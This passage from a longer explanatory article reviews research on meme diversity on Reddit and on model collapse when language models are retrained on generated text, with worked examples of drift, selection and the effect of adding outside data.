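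Among the other 95 percent of Reddit posts, by contrast, those with higher canonicity had better scores. In *Hitting the Front Page Triggers an Evolutionary Arms Race*, a blog post about the study, Coscia calls this a "canonicity sandwich", because unusual posts have both the best and the worst scores, with familiar posts in between. *Popularity Spikes Hurt Future Chances For Viral Propagation of Protomemes*, the version he published in Communications of the ACM, presents this as a correction to the 2014 study. Successful memes are unlike other memes, but being different does not guarantee success. Coscia compares this to mutation, which usually does not benefit an organism, though he did not test the comparison.

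Canonicity also depends heavily on the length of the title. "Grumpy cat mortgage" scores 0.67, but a title with "grumpy cat" and seven words as rare as "mortgage" scores (2 + 0.07) / 9, or 0.23. The coefficient behind the halved odds is about −0.7 for a full point of canonicity. If it applies to the measure as defined here, the short title's odds of reaching the top 5 percent are about a quarter lower than the long one's, even though its extra word is just as rare. Because Coscia's equation has no term for length, part of the apparent advantage of originality could be an advantage of longer titles, which may tell a better story.

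### Little-known and well-connected sites

Coscia and Vandeweerdt did account for length in *Posts on central websites need less originality to be noticed* (2022). They studied 3.1 million Reddit posts from December 2019 that linked to other websites, and asked whether an original title matters more when the link goes to an obscure site.

They measured a title's originality by how hard it was to predict each word from the previous one. They estimated the probability of every pair of neighbouring words from the past 30 days of posts, averaged the probabilities over the title, and took the negative logarithm. An average probability of 0.1 gives an originality of 2.3, and 0.01 gives 4.6. They measured a site's centrality by counting the other sites in the data that linked to it, using Common Crawl's map of links between domains.

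Coscia and Vandeweerdt illustrate the result with a typical post to the subreddit r/videos. If the post linked to a site with low centrality, its chance of getting at least one upvote rose from 11.1 percent with the least original title to 16.5 percent with the most original. If the site had high centrality, the chance fell from 19.2 to 16.3 percent. The well-connected site's large advantage therefore disappeared when titles were most original. They suggest that readers trust a name they recognise unless the title gives them something else to judge by. The pattern held for several definitions of originality and centrality, and also on Twitter.

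Few titles are at either extreme, so the difference between two ordinary titles would be much smaller. Originality also had little effect on whether a post reached the top 10 percent. The chance rose from 8.8 to 9 percent for the obscure site and from 7.8 to 8.3 percent for the central one, and neither change was statistically significant. Other measures gave mixed results.

This fits poorly with the canonicity study, in which unusual posts did better at the top and worse everywhere else. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one compares a post with others that use the same recently popular phrase and the other compares it with Reddit titles in general. They also treat length differently, which may matter. Still, the case that originality makes a post a hit is weaker than it looked in 2017.

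Although central sites gained nothing from original titles, links to them had slightly more original titles on average. Coscia and Vandeweerdt found that originality was more concentrated in the core of the network than in any of 10,000 random rearrangements. But the correlation between centrality and originality was only 0.03 to 0.07, so centrality accounts for at most half a percent of the variation in originality. Reddit users also gave the posts their titles, so the titles are weak evidence of whether the linked pages were original.

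Readers therefore provide a modest incentive to avoid the most predictable wording in text from an obscure site. There is no such incentive on a large platform, where the same text may even do better for being predictable.

### Popularity without content

All of this assumes that a meme's content affects its success. In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012) showed that much of what happens on social media can be explained without that assumption. They used a simulation in which memes have no content and none is more appealing than another.

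Each simulated user has a screen, which shows recent posts from the people they follow, and a memory of memes they have posted. Users sometimes start a new meme and otherwise pass on an old one. Posts disappear from the screen after a while, so a meme that nobody passes on in time is lost. If a few users happen to pass on a meme early, it appears on more screens and has more chances to spread. According to *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), a review of such models, competition is stronger when posts stay on the screen for less time.

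Weng and colleagues compared the simulation with 120 million retweets by 12.5 million Twitter users. A few simulated memes became hugely popular while most barely spread, much as on Twitter. The simulation no longer matched Twitter if they removed either the social network or the limit on attention, as Indiana University reported in *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012).

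Memes in this model succeed through drift, not selection, as in the village that learned the wrong words to a song. The model shows that popularity can become this unequal without selection, but it doesn't rule selection out. The Journalist's Resource notes that the model's creators did not claim that a meme's appeal is irrelevant. Coscia sees no contradiction between the model and his own work. He compares it to an account of feudalism that explains why there had to be emperors but not which people became emperors.

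Given this model, if a handful of stock phrases dominates a large body of machine text, we can't conclude that they are catchier than the rest, or that readers and filters preferred them. We also can't conclude that diversity is falling. If new memes keep arriving, a pool can always have a few dominant memes without becoming more concentrated, because the dominant memes keep changing.

### Diversity as Reddit grew

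In *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem*, Ford, Krohn and Weninger (2021) come closest to measuring homogenisation in a meme pool. They searched every Reddit post and comment from 2010 to 2020 for 352 popular text memes from the reference site Know Your Meme, such as "do you even lift" and "kill it with fire". To adjust for Reddit's growth over the period, they divided the number of uses of each meme by the number of uses of 5,000 randomly chosen words.

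On that measure, memes took up an almost constant share of what people wrote. Ford and colleagues infer that attention limits how many memes Reddit can sustain. If memes increase only in proportion to text, they have to compete for a roughly fixed share of the site.

They measured diversity with Simpson's index, which is approximately one minus the sum of squared shares, so a lower index means less diversity. They calculated it for every subreddit in every month and averaged the results. The average fell by 0.48 percent a year. At that rate, an index of 0.80 would fall to about 0.76 in ten years.

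This is a small decline in the variety of memes within communities, and it doesn't show that Reddit as a whole became less diverse. Suppose two subreddits each use memes A and B equally. The index is 0.5 within each subreddit and 0.5 for the two together. If one later uses A for 80 percent of its memes and B for the rest, while the other does the same with C and D, the index falls to 0.32 within each but rises to 0.66 for the two together. Ford and colleagues think Reddit was splitting into narrower communities.

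The average could fall without any subreddit changing. If 100 subreddits have an index of 0.8 and 20 new, more specialised ones are added with an index of 0.6, the average drops to about 0.77. The number of subreddits that used memes did grow over the decade.

The choice of memes could also have caused some of the decline. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that recent memes were less likely to make the list, because Know Your Meme counts page views over a meme's whole history. A subreddit that replaced some of its old memes with new ones not on the list would appear to have lost variety. The researchers also searched for exact wordings, so a meme would seem to become rarer if people started varying it more.

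Ford and colleagues also report that memes have become shorter-lived, and see this as a sign of stronger competition. They counted a meme as alive while its use stayed above a small fraction of its peak. But their data end in January 2020, so a meme that appeared at the start of 2018 could have a measured life of at most two years, even if people still use it today. This alone would make later memes look shorter-lived. Other measures showed no acceleration, and memes rose to their peaks and fell from them about as fast in 2019 as in 2010.

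Picture memes seem to have become more varied over the same period, at least in the number of templates. In *Entropy and complexity unveil the landscape of memes evolution*, Valensise, Serra and colleagues (2021) used software to sort about 2 million pictures from four subreddits into templates. They estimate that the number of new templates doubled about every six months. That rate probably didn't hold for the whole period, because eight years of it would mean a 65,000-fold increase. The number of pictures was also growing very fast. And the number of templates doesn't measure how evenly people used them; new templates add little diversity if most people keep using the same few.

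Neither study compares communities with strong and weak competition, so neither can show that competition changed diversity. Together, they make it hard to argue that a growing pool of human memes must become uniform. Over ten years of rapid growth, one measure of diversity fell slightly within communities, while another, the number of templates, rose greatly.

### Volume and score

When a phrase becomes popular, imitators make posts more alike, but voters give the imitations lower scores. Which effect matters more for later text depends on whether the people and models that write it learn from all posts or mainly from the ones others liked.

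The figures from the front-page study give a rough idea of how counting posts differs from weighting them by score. Suppose a phrase normally appears in 100 posts a day, each with a score of 10. The day after it reaches the front page of Reddit, it appears in 115 posts, each with a score of 9. The phrase is then 15 percent more common by number of posts, but only 3.5 percent more common when each post is weighted by its score (115 × 9 = 1,035 points instead of 1,000). On Hacker News, it would appear in 108 posts with a score of 7.7, or about 832 points, making it 8 percent more common by number of posts and 17 percent less common by score. These calculations treat the median score as the average and all of the extra posts as imitations, so only the contrast between the two ways of counting is meaningful.

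If score decides what people copy, votes against imitations can act as negative frequency-dependent selection, favouring rare phrases. But the effect of filtering text by score depends on the cutoff. Judging by the canonicity study, a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring Reddit posts will favour unusual wording. A filter that removes only the lowest-scoring posts could make the wording of the collection more uniform, even if the voters dislike copies, because unusual posts are also common among those with low scores.

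On Reddit, a low score keeps a post out of sight, so few people see a failed imitation and few imitate it. A web crawler, however, can save a page that no reader liked, and someone who uses a model to publish thousands of pages can continue at little cost even if nobody reads most of them. Unless search rankings, links or a corpus builder's filters reflect readers' judgement, a failed imitation adds as much to the training corpus as a successful original of the same length.

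## Mathematical models of a text pool that learns from itself

On Reddit, imitation makes a popular phrase more common while voters mark the imitations down, and the two effects can't be separated in the data. A mathematical model can include one effect without the other, and the simplest model includes neither. In that model, a generator learns how common each form (a word, phrase or template) is, writes new text with the same frequencies, and then learns from that text. Even without either effect, the pool of text becomes less diverse.

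### Drift

In the basic model of Riis, the generator writes M tokens in each round, choosing each one at random according to the current shares. The new batch then replaces a share α of the pool. If a form has share μ and turns up K times in the batch, its next share is

(1 − α)μ + αK/M

On average K is μM, so the expected share doesn't change. But K varies by chance, which gives the next share a variance of

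α²μ(1 − μ) / M

When α is 1, this is the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use to study alleles that neither help nor harm their carriers.

A rare form may be missing from a batch by chance. The probability that M draws all miss a form with share p is (1 − p)^M. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 100,000 tokens and the generator writes 120,000 tokens, the batch size in a run that Riis based on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. The batch would contain 1.2 copies of the word on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.99999^120,000, or about 0.30. If a batch without the word replaces the whole pool, the word is lost permanently, because this generator can only write words that appear in the pool.

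The variance also determines how fast the pool as a whole loses diversity. Let S be the sum of squared shares, so that 1 − S is the chance that two random picks from the pool differ. The expected square of a share is the square of its expected value plus its variance:

p² + α²p(1 − p) / M

Adding this up over all forms gives the expected value of S in the next round. The shares sum to 1, so the p(1 − p) terms add up to 1 − S, and

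expected next S = S + α²(1 − S) / M

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

expected next diversity = (1 − S) × (1 − α²/M)

The pool therefore loses a fraction α²/M of its expected diversity every round, even though no form is catchier than another and none affects another's chances. For the travel guide templates with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, S is 0.46 and the diversity is 0.54. If 100 new guides replace all the old ones each round, the expected diversity falls by 1 percent a round and halves in 69 rounds.

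Drift reduces diversity extremely slowly in a large pool. With 120,000 tokens a round, diversity would take about 83,000 rounds to halve, although the first round would remove 30 percent of the words as rare as the one above. With the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, it would take about ten trillion rounds. Drift can remove the rarest forms from a large corpus, but it can't noticeably change the relative frequencies of common ones within a few generations of models.

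This assumes that the draws are independent, but texts on the web are not. If one company uses a single prompt to produce a million travel guides, they may all follow the same template. The number of separate choices behind the text matters more than the number of pages and could be far smaller.

Riis shows that a form with k copies in a pool of M tokens eventually takes over with probability k/M and otherwise disappears. This holds for any fraction α of the pool replaced each round, as long as α is above zero. Replacing less of the pool each round only delays the outcome.

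### How soon rare forms disappear

Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, worked out how long this takes when each batch replaces the whole pool. They approximated the share of each form by a separate random process. The probability that a form starting with k copies has disappeared by round t is then about

e^(−2k/t)

A form that starts with one copy has a probability of about 0.85 of disappearing by round 12. The probability is 0.19 for a form that starts with ten copies, and less than one in ten million for a form that starts with a hundred.

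These figures help to explain what happened when Riis fitted a simple model to Doyle's fiction and retrained it on its own output. The model chose each word based on the previous two. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47 percent of Doyle's distinct words remained, but only 21 percent of his distinct three-word sequences. Many words in any book occur only once or twice. A sequence can't occur more often than its rarest word, and usually occurs much less often, so drift removes unusual phrasing before unusual vocabulary. When each batch replaced only half of the pool, 84 percent of the words and 68 percent of the sequences survived.

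To find when a pool loses its first form, Benati and colleagues multiplied together the chances that each form is still there:

chance of no loss by round t = (1 − e^(−2k₁/t)) × (1 − e^(−2k₂/t)) × …

In simulations with 100 forms and a million draws per round, the first form disappeared after 45.6 rounds on average, while the law predicted 46.4. The rarest forms must have started with tens of copies rather than thousands, or they would have lasted far longer. The law also predicted when a small neural network, trained repeatedly on its own output, would lose the first of 30 states.

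If each form's share of the pool stays the same, a pool ten times as large takes ten times as long before the first form disappears. But a larger collection of real text also contains more words that occur only once, so the first losses come quickly at any size.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

So far, new text has displaced old text, but web archives also keep the old pages. Suppose the pool starts with one batch of human text and gains a generated batch of the same size each round. Batch t then makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, and so on. The fraction of diversity lost in round t is 1/(M(t + 1)²), and over infinitely many rounds the losses add up to no more than

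(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) / M ≈ 0.64 / M

This is less than the loss from a single round of full replacement. With batches of 100 travel guides, accumulation loses at most 0.64 percent of the expected diversity over all rounds combined, while replacement loses 1 percent every round. The human batch's share of the pool shrinks toward zero, but the early generated batches are close copies of it, and each later batch is too small a part of the pool to change its makeup much.

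Rapid growth in the output of generated text makes little difference. If every batch is as large as the whole existing pool, α stays at 1/2, but each batch is twice the size of the last, so the sampling error shrinks. Starting from 100 guides, the total loss would be about 0.5 percent.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider class of models. When data accumulate, a model can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, given standard statistical assumptions and samples that grow slowly with the number of rounds. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, though the paper's examples of this are artificial.

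Random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction do not. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) includes an example in which each round replaces the data and adds both a random error and a small bias. If the sample size in round t is proportional to t^1.5, the total random error stays finite, but the total bias grows without limit. The sample size has to grow faster than t² to keep the total bias finite. Accumulation has the same weakness, which matters once the pool is subject to selection.

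### Favouring the rare or the common

Now suppose a template's success depends on how common it is. Its fitness is the relative number of copies each existing copy leaves in the next round. Its new share is its current share times its fitness, divided by the sum of these products over all templates.

If readers tire of common templates, the fitness of a template with share p might be 1 − 0.5p. The three travel guide templates would then have fitnesses of 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95. Multiplying each fitness by the template's share gives 0.42, 0.255 and 0.095. Dividing these by their sum, 0.77, gives new shares of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. If writers instead copy whatever is already common, the fitness might be 1 + 0.5p. The table ignores drift.

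| Fitness | Shares after one round | Sum of squares after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 − 0.5p (favours the rare) | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 1 + 0.5p (favours the common) | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The templates compete under both kinds of selection, but in the long run the first kind makes them equally common and the second leaves only one.

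The penalty for similarity that Coscia found resembles selection that favors rare templates. But his correlations don't show how steeply success falls as a template becomes more common, so neither the straight line nor the strength of 0.5 comes from his data. A rare template can also be similar to a common one. Suppose the third template, with a share of 0.1, is a near-copy of the first, and readers tire of the two as if they were one template. Both then have a fitness of 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, while the second template has 0.85. The third template's share falls to 0.09, although it was already the rarest. Eventually the second template makes up half the pool and the other two share the rest, so the sum of squares settles at about 0.44 instead of 0.33.

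A language model's temperature setting can make common forms more common, even without selection by readers. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 makes likely choices likelier. If a model chose among the three templates at a temperature of 0.8, their shares would become 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, and the sum of squares would rise from 0.46 to 0.51 in one round. After five rounds of learning from its own output at that setting, the sum of squares would reach 0.80. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models apply temperature to tokens, not to whole templates.

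Selection can outweigh drift even when it is far weaker than in these examples. With a strength of 0.001 instead of 0.5, favouring common forms raises the sum of squares by about 0.000065 in the first round. Drift raises it by 0.54/M, which is about the same when there are 8,000 guides and smaller in any larger pool. In a pool of millions of independently written pages, a preference too weak for anyone to notice would change the shares of common forms more than chance would.

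Accumulation protects a pool much less against selection than against drift. The effect of selection in each round is proportional to α, not α², and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but slowly. After 1,000 rounds it is only about 6.5. A steady preference would therefore change an accumulating pool in 1,000 rounds roughly as much as it would change a fully replaced pool in six or seven.

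Selection may also move a pool without narrowing it. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, model the features of generated images the way geneticists model traits such as height. In their model, discarding the images at one extreme shifts the average a little each round, while the variance settles at a stable level. A measure of diversity alone would miss this shift. In tests on actual image models, they found that the models still deteriorated when the training data accumulated, as one would expect if the errors were systematic.

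### Publication that copies and publication that judges

Riis's second main result concerns what happens to structure that spans many tokens, such as an argument or the setup of a joke, when publication is selective. It does not address how common each word is.

His agents are n-gram models, which choose each token based on the previous n − 1. In the endlessly repeated text AABBAABB, each letter is followed by A half the time and by B half the time. An agent that uses only the previous letter therefore writes a random string in which A and B are equally likely at each step. This string has the same frequencies of letters and letter pairs as the original, but loses the repeating pattern.

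The loss shows up in blocks of three letters. The original contains only AAB, ABB, BBA and BAA, each a quarter of the time, while the copy contains all eight possible blocks, each an eighth of the time. Riis measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the original's blocks using a code designed for the copy. Every block in the original is twice as common there as in the copy, so the gap is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

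He calls publication descriptive if agents publish what the existing statistics suggest, without applying any standard of their own. Some of these agents may look L tokens beyond the usual n before choosing. Riis proves that the only stable pools under descriptive publication are ones that an agent without this lookahead could have written. Looking ahead then has no benefit. Publication is normative if it rewards quality, correctness or novelty. If the standard requires structure longer than n tokens, and publication favours good text gradually instead of applying a sharp cutoff, a stable pool retains some of that structure. The gap between the pool and a short-memory copy of it is then above zero and at most

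L × log₂ s bits

where s is the number of different tokens. The AABB text reaches this limit, with L = 1 and s = 2.

Riis illustrates the difference with five tokens, n = 3 and L = 2, for which the gap can be at most 2 × log₂ 5, or 4.64 bits. After 40 rounds, the gap was almost zero under descriptive publication and 2.57 bits, or 55 percent of the maximum, under normative publication.

The run is a weaker demonstration than it seems, so the case against descriptive publication rests on the proof. In every round, the agents that publish normatively supply 80 percent of the text by drawing from a fixed set of 30 random five-token blocks, without judging anything. A pool that receives that much structured text from outside will stay structured. The run doesn't show that a filter could recover such structure from the output of agents that can't produce it. The starting text also came from a three-token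 model, so the descriptive run had little structure longer than three tokens to lose.

Text can also lose structure without becoming more uniform. When AABB turns into random letters, the sum of squared shares for three-letter blocks falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so diversity increases by this measure. A filter can preserve structure while making text more uniform. In the Doyle run, Riis had one version of the model favour words from which it could continue for at least five more steps without falling back on a shorter memory. This version kept more of its three-word patterns than the unfiltered one, but its text became more repetitive.

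Riis does not claim that modern language models behave like n-gram agents. Modern models' context windows can exceed 100,000 tokens, which is longer than almost any web page, so a theorem about structure beyond the window has little bearing on the text within a page. These models also give some probability to sequences they have never seen, so a phrase missing from one batch can return in the next. One result that carries over more easily is that a model trained to predict published text will learn the frequencies in that text, including the effects of any filter, even if it never applies the filter itself.

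### When people choose the best output

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a filter of this kind. Users of the image generator Midjourney get four pictures for each prompt and pick the one they want in higher resolution, and at least one training dataset consists of the pictures they picked. In the mathematical version, a person sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is a score for how much people like it. The next model learns only from the picks. If K is very large, the new share of an output is

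p × e^r / (average of e^r over the pool)

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises towards its maximum and the variance of e^r falls to zero. In the end only the most-liked outputs remain. If several outputs tie for most liked, they all remain, in their original proportions to one another.

This selection doesn't depend on how common an output is, and its effect on diversity can change direction. Suppose people prefer the rarest of the three travel guide templates, which has a score of 1 while the others have 0. Its share grows from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.45 and 0.69 over the first three rounds, and reaches 0.94 by the fifth. The sum of squared shares first falls from 0.46 to 0.38 and 0.37, then rises to 0.53 in the third round and 0.89 by the fifth. Someone who measured only the first two rounds would conclude that human choice was making the pool more diverse.

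Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with a generator of small pictures in ten categories. When they used a classifier to favour pictures that looked like planes, the generator ended up producing almost nothing else. In another run they favoured pictures that the classifier could confidently assign to a category, whichever it was. The categories' shares still became steadily more unequal, presumably because some categories are easier to recognise. A filter for well-written text could favour some subjects or styles in the same way.

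Mixing in real data limits the damage. If half of each round's data comes from the original distribution, a template that began with a share of 0.3 can never fall below 0.15. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the whole distribution can move, provided that curated output makes up less than 1/K of the total, where K is the number of options people choose from. With four pictures to choose from, the curated share must be less than a quarter. Above that level the pool may still be stable, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

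People also disagree about which outputs are best, and Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that this disagreement can keep several kinds of output in the pool, even without real data. If 30 percent of choices follow one preference and 70 percent another, and the two favour very different outputs, the pool should approach a 30–70 mixture of those outputs.

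Their own experiment with pictures suggests that minorities do worse than this. They measured diversity across the ten categories by entropy, which has a maximum of 2.30. It was 1.10 when two preferences each governed half of the choices and 0.79 when the split was 40–60. At 30–70 it was only 0.04, about the same as with a single preference, whereas a 30–70 mixture of just two categories would have had an entropy of 0.61.

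The theory also assumes that people choose from a very large number of candidates. With only a few, a minority preference can die out. Suppose that 30 percent of people always pick template A if they can, and the rest always pick B. If each person sees two drafts and A has a share of *a*, its next share is

0.3 × (1 − (1 − a)²) + 0.7 × a²

The first term covers people who want A and see at least one draft of it, and the second covers people who want B but see only A. The share of A starts at 0.30, falls to 0.22 in one round, and then falls towards zero. With four drafts, it settles at about 0.12. It stays near 0.30 only if the number of drafts is very large. Varied tastes therefore preserve variety only if people see enough variety to act on their tastes.

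All these models treat preferences as fixed, but people may come to like what they see often, or get bored with it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model. The risks it lists include drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity. Real data again has a stabilising effect.

### How much outside text is enough

A small amount of outside data can stop drift. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studied exponential families, which are fairly simple statistical models described completely by a limited set of parameters. The work later appeared in Physical Review Letters (Foffano, *Lost in Retraining*, ICTP).

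In one example, Jangjoo and colleagues use a row of switches, each either up or down. A model estimates how often the switches are up, generates new rows at that rate, and estimates the rate again from those rows. The expected rate never changes, as in Riis's model, but chance eventually leaves every switch up or every switch down. The model can't recover because the rows it generates no longer contain the other position. When the researchers added one outside row to the 50 generated ones in every round, the model never collapsed permanently in ten million rounds.

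They show that one outside data point per round can be enough however many the model generates, which seems surprising, since one row among a billion should make no difference. A short calculation for the travel guides shows why it does. Suppose each round consists of M generated guides and *m* outside ones, with *m* much smaller than M. Let D be the current diversity and D₀ the diversity of the outside source. Drift removes about D/M each round. About 2m/M of all possible pairs of guides include an outside one, and on average these pairs differ with probability D₀ instead of D. Gains and losses balance when

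D / M = 2m(D₀ − D) / M

M cancels out, which leaves

D = D₀ × 2m / (2m + 1)

Adding one outside guide per round preserves two-thirds of the original diversity on average, and adding ten preserves 95 percent, whether the model generates a thousand guides or a billion. Pool size doesn't matter because a larger pool reduces the influence of each outside guide and the effect of chance by the same proportion.

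For the same reason, the result is less useful than it sounds. In a very large pool, drift would take an enormous number of rounds to reduce diversity even without outside data. One outside guide per round also does little to keep rare templates in the pool. In the simple drift model, a template that accounts for 1 percent of outside guides would be missing from a pool of a million guides about three-quarters of the time.

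Jangjoo and colleagues require outside data in every round, and say that the benefit depends on the details of the model and the source. Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'*, which dates the journal publication to May 2026, goes further and says that a single real data point prevented collapse every time. Regularisation, which pulls a model's parameters towards preset values, also prevented collapse in the example with switches, but failed in another in which the model estimated an average count. Jangjoo and colleagues also point out that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the models they analysed.

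Outside data can also reach a model indirectly, through other models. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), whether a model in a network collapses depends on whether a chain of training data connects it to an unstable source. A model trained entirely on another's output can remain stable if the other model learns only from stable sources.

Keeping the pool varied takes much more outside data under selection than under drift. Suppose writers favour common templates as in the earlier example, with a fitness of 1 + 0.5p, and a tenth of the guides in each round come from the original distribution. The leading template still grows from 60 to 88 percent of the pool, and the sum of squared shares settles at about 0.78. If one guide in a million comes from outside, the other two templates together end up with about one guide in a million.

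## Experiments that retrain language models on their own text

A trained network introduces errors and tendencies that aren't in the equations of a mathematical model of copying. Several research groups have therefore trained real language models on the output of earlier ones and measured what disappears. Most of these models are tiny by current standards, with 9 million to 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because each experiment requires a series of them.

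### The first chains

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model output. The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the collection into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block and had it write the next 64. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated the process through generation 9 and ran the whole sequence five times.

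They scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. A second version of the experiment included a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation's training, and perplexity rose only slightly. That version also trained the models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole difference.

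Perplexity on real text does not measure diversity, but Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score what the later ones wrote. Over the generations, the first model assigned very high probability to more and more of this text. A small but growing part was text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the generation-9 model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Most of the text thus became more uniform, while accumulated errors added strange new material.

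Drift and beam search both contribute to this narrowing. The models generated text by beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations and outputs the best, instead of picking words at random. This favours common forms, as a very low temperature does. If 70 percent of articles continue a sentence one way and 30 percent another, random sampling would roughly preserve those shares, while beam search could produce the first continuation every time.

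### Vocabulary, syntax and meaning

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured diversity directly. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family, on three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories from Reddit prompts. They fine-tuned the first model on human writing. For each of the next five, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M only on the previous model's output.

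The table gives three of their measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The first is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct in samples of fixed length. The second is the average difference between the grammatical structures of sentences, and the third is the average difference between sentence embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning.

| Task | Measure | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
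|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Three-word sequences | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Syntax | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Three-word sequences | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Syntax | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Three-word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Syntax | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

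Much of the loss in diversity happened before any model had trained on synthetic text. In stories, the percentage of distinct three-word sequences fell by 32 points in total, and 26 points of that drop came between the human stories and those of the first model, which was trained only on human writing. Retraining on synthetic text had a larger effect on syntactic diversity, which fell by more than half between the first and sixth story models.

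Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in the most creative task, writing stories. That holds for syntax, but the share of distinct three-word sequences fell least for stories. Between the first and sixth models, it fell by 13 percent for stories, 28 percent for news summaries and 39 percent for abstracts. The tasks also used different temperatures (0.7 for stories, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.3 for summaries), so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the temperature.

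Diversity of meaning hardly changed, partly because the models received the original news articles, paper titles and story prompts, all written by people, in every round. A model that summarises thousands of different articles will write about many subjects, even if its phrasing is repetitive. People who ask a model for travel guides to different towns supply variety in the same way. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if models also chose the subjects.

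Researchers in this field often end an abstract with a link to their code, and this stock phrase spread through the abstracts without any reader preferring it. After a few rounds, the models were adding link after link, and one abstract from the fifth round contained five of them.

Guo and colleagues tried two changes to the story experiment. In one, they used software to rate how acceptable each generated text was as English and discarded the worst 20 percent before training the next model. Diversity fell considerably faster, presumably because the software rated ordinary sentences higher. In the other, they added human stories that no earlier model had been trained on, equal to a tenth of the original dataset in each round, but this barely slowed the decline. Even the first model, trained only on human stories, wrote repetitively, so the added stories could at best have kept diversity near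 that model's level rather than the human level.

### Keeping the old data

In the main version of both experiments, new text replaced all of the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. Each model then generated a dataset the same size as TinyStories, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it.

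They measured cross-entropy loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. The first GPT-2 model had a loss of 1.82, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.16. With replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. With accumulation, it fell slightly, to 1.74 by the fourth. When the models generated text at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model with replacement, but was 1.75 in the fourth with accumulation. The larger models followed the same pattern.

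Accumulation also gives later models more data. To account for this, the researchers replaced the old data with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. The loss still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth model, so keeping the old text helped, not just having more text. The slight improvement under accumulation is harder to interpret, because one pass through a larger dataset also means more training.

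These experiments don't show that accumulation preserves diversity in text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data came from language models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also scored the text models by loss. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the generated faces still became less diverse. They still varied in major features such as gender, but the later models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. A text model could likewise stop using rare phrases while its average loss stayed low.

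### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers who agree about the data can still disagree about whether a model has collapsed, because they define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three are based on error on real data, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. One is a change in how fast error falls as the training set grows. The other four describe the model's output: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole categories disappear or blur together, rare items disappear, or the model produces things unlike anything in the real data.

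Their example is an image generator whose error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who built it said it had collapsed because its error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Shrinking variance, missing categories and missing rare items are all forms of homogenisation, whereas invented material can make output more diverse, as the jackrabbits did. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proposes another definition, based on what happens in a single chain of models, on the grounds that nobody can afford to train many chains and average them.

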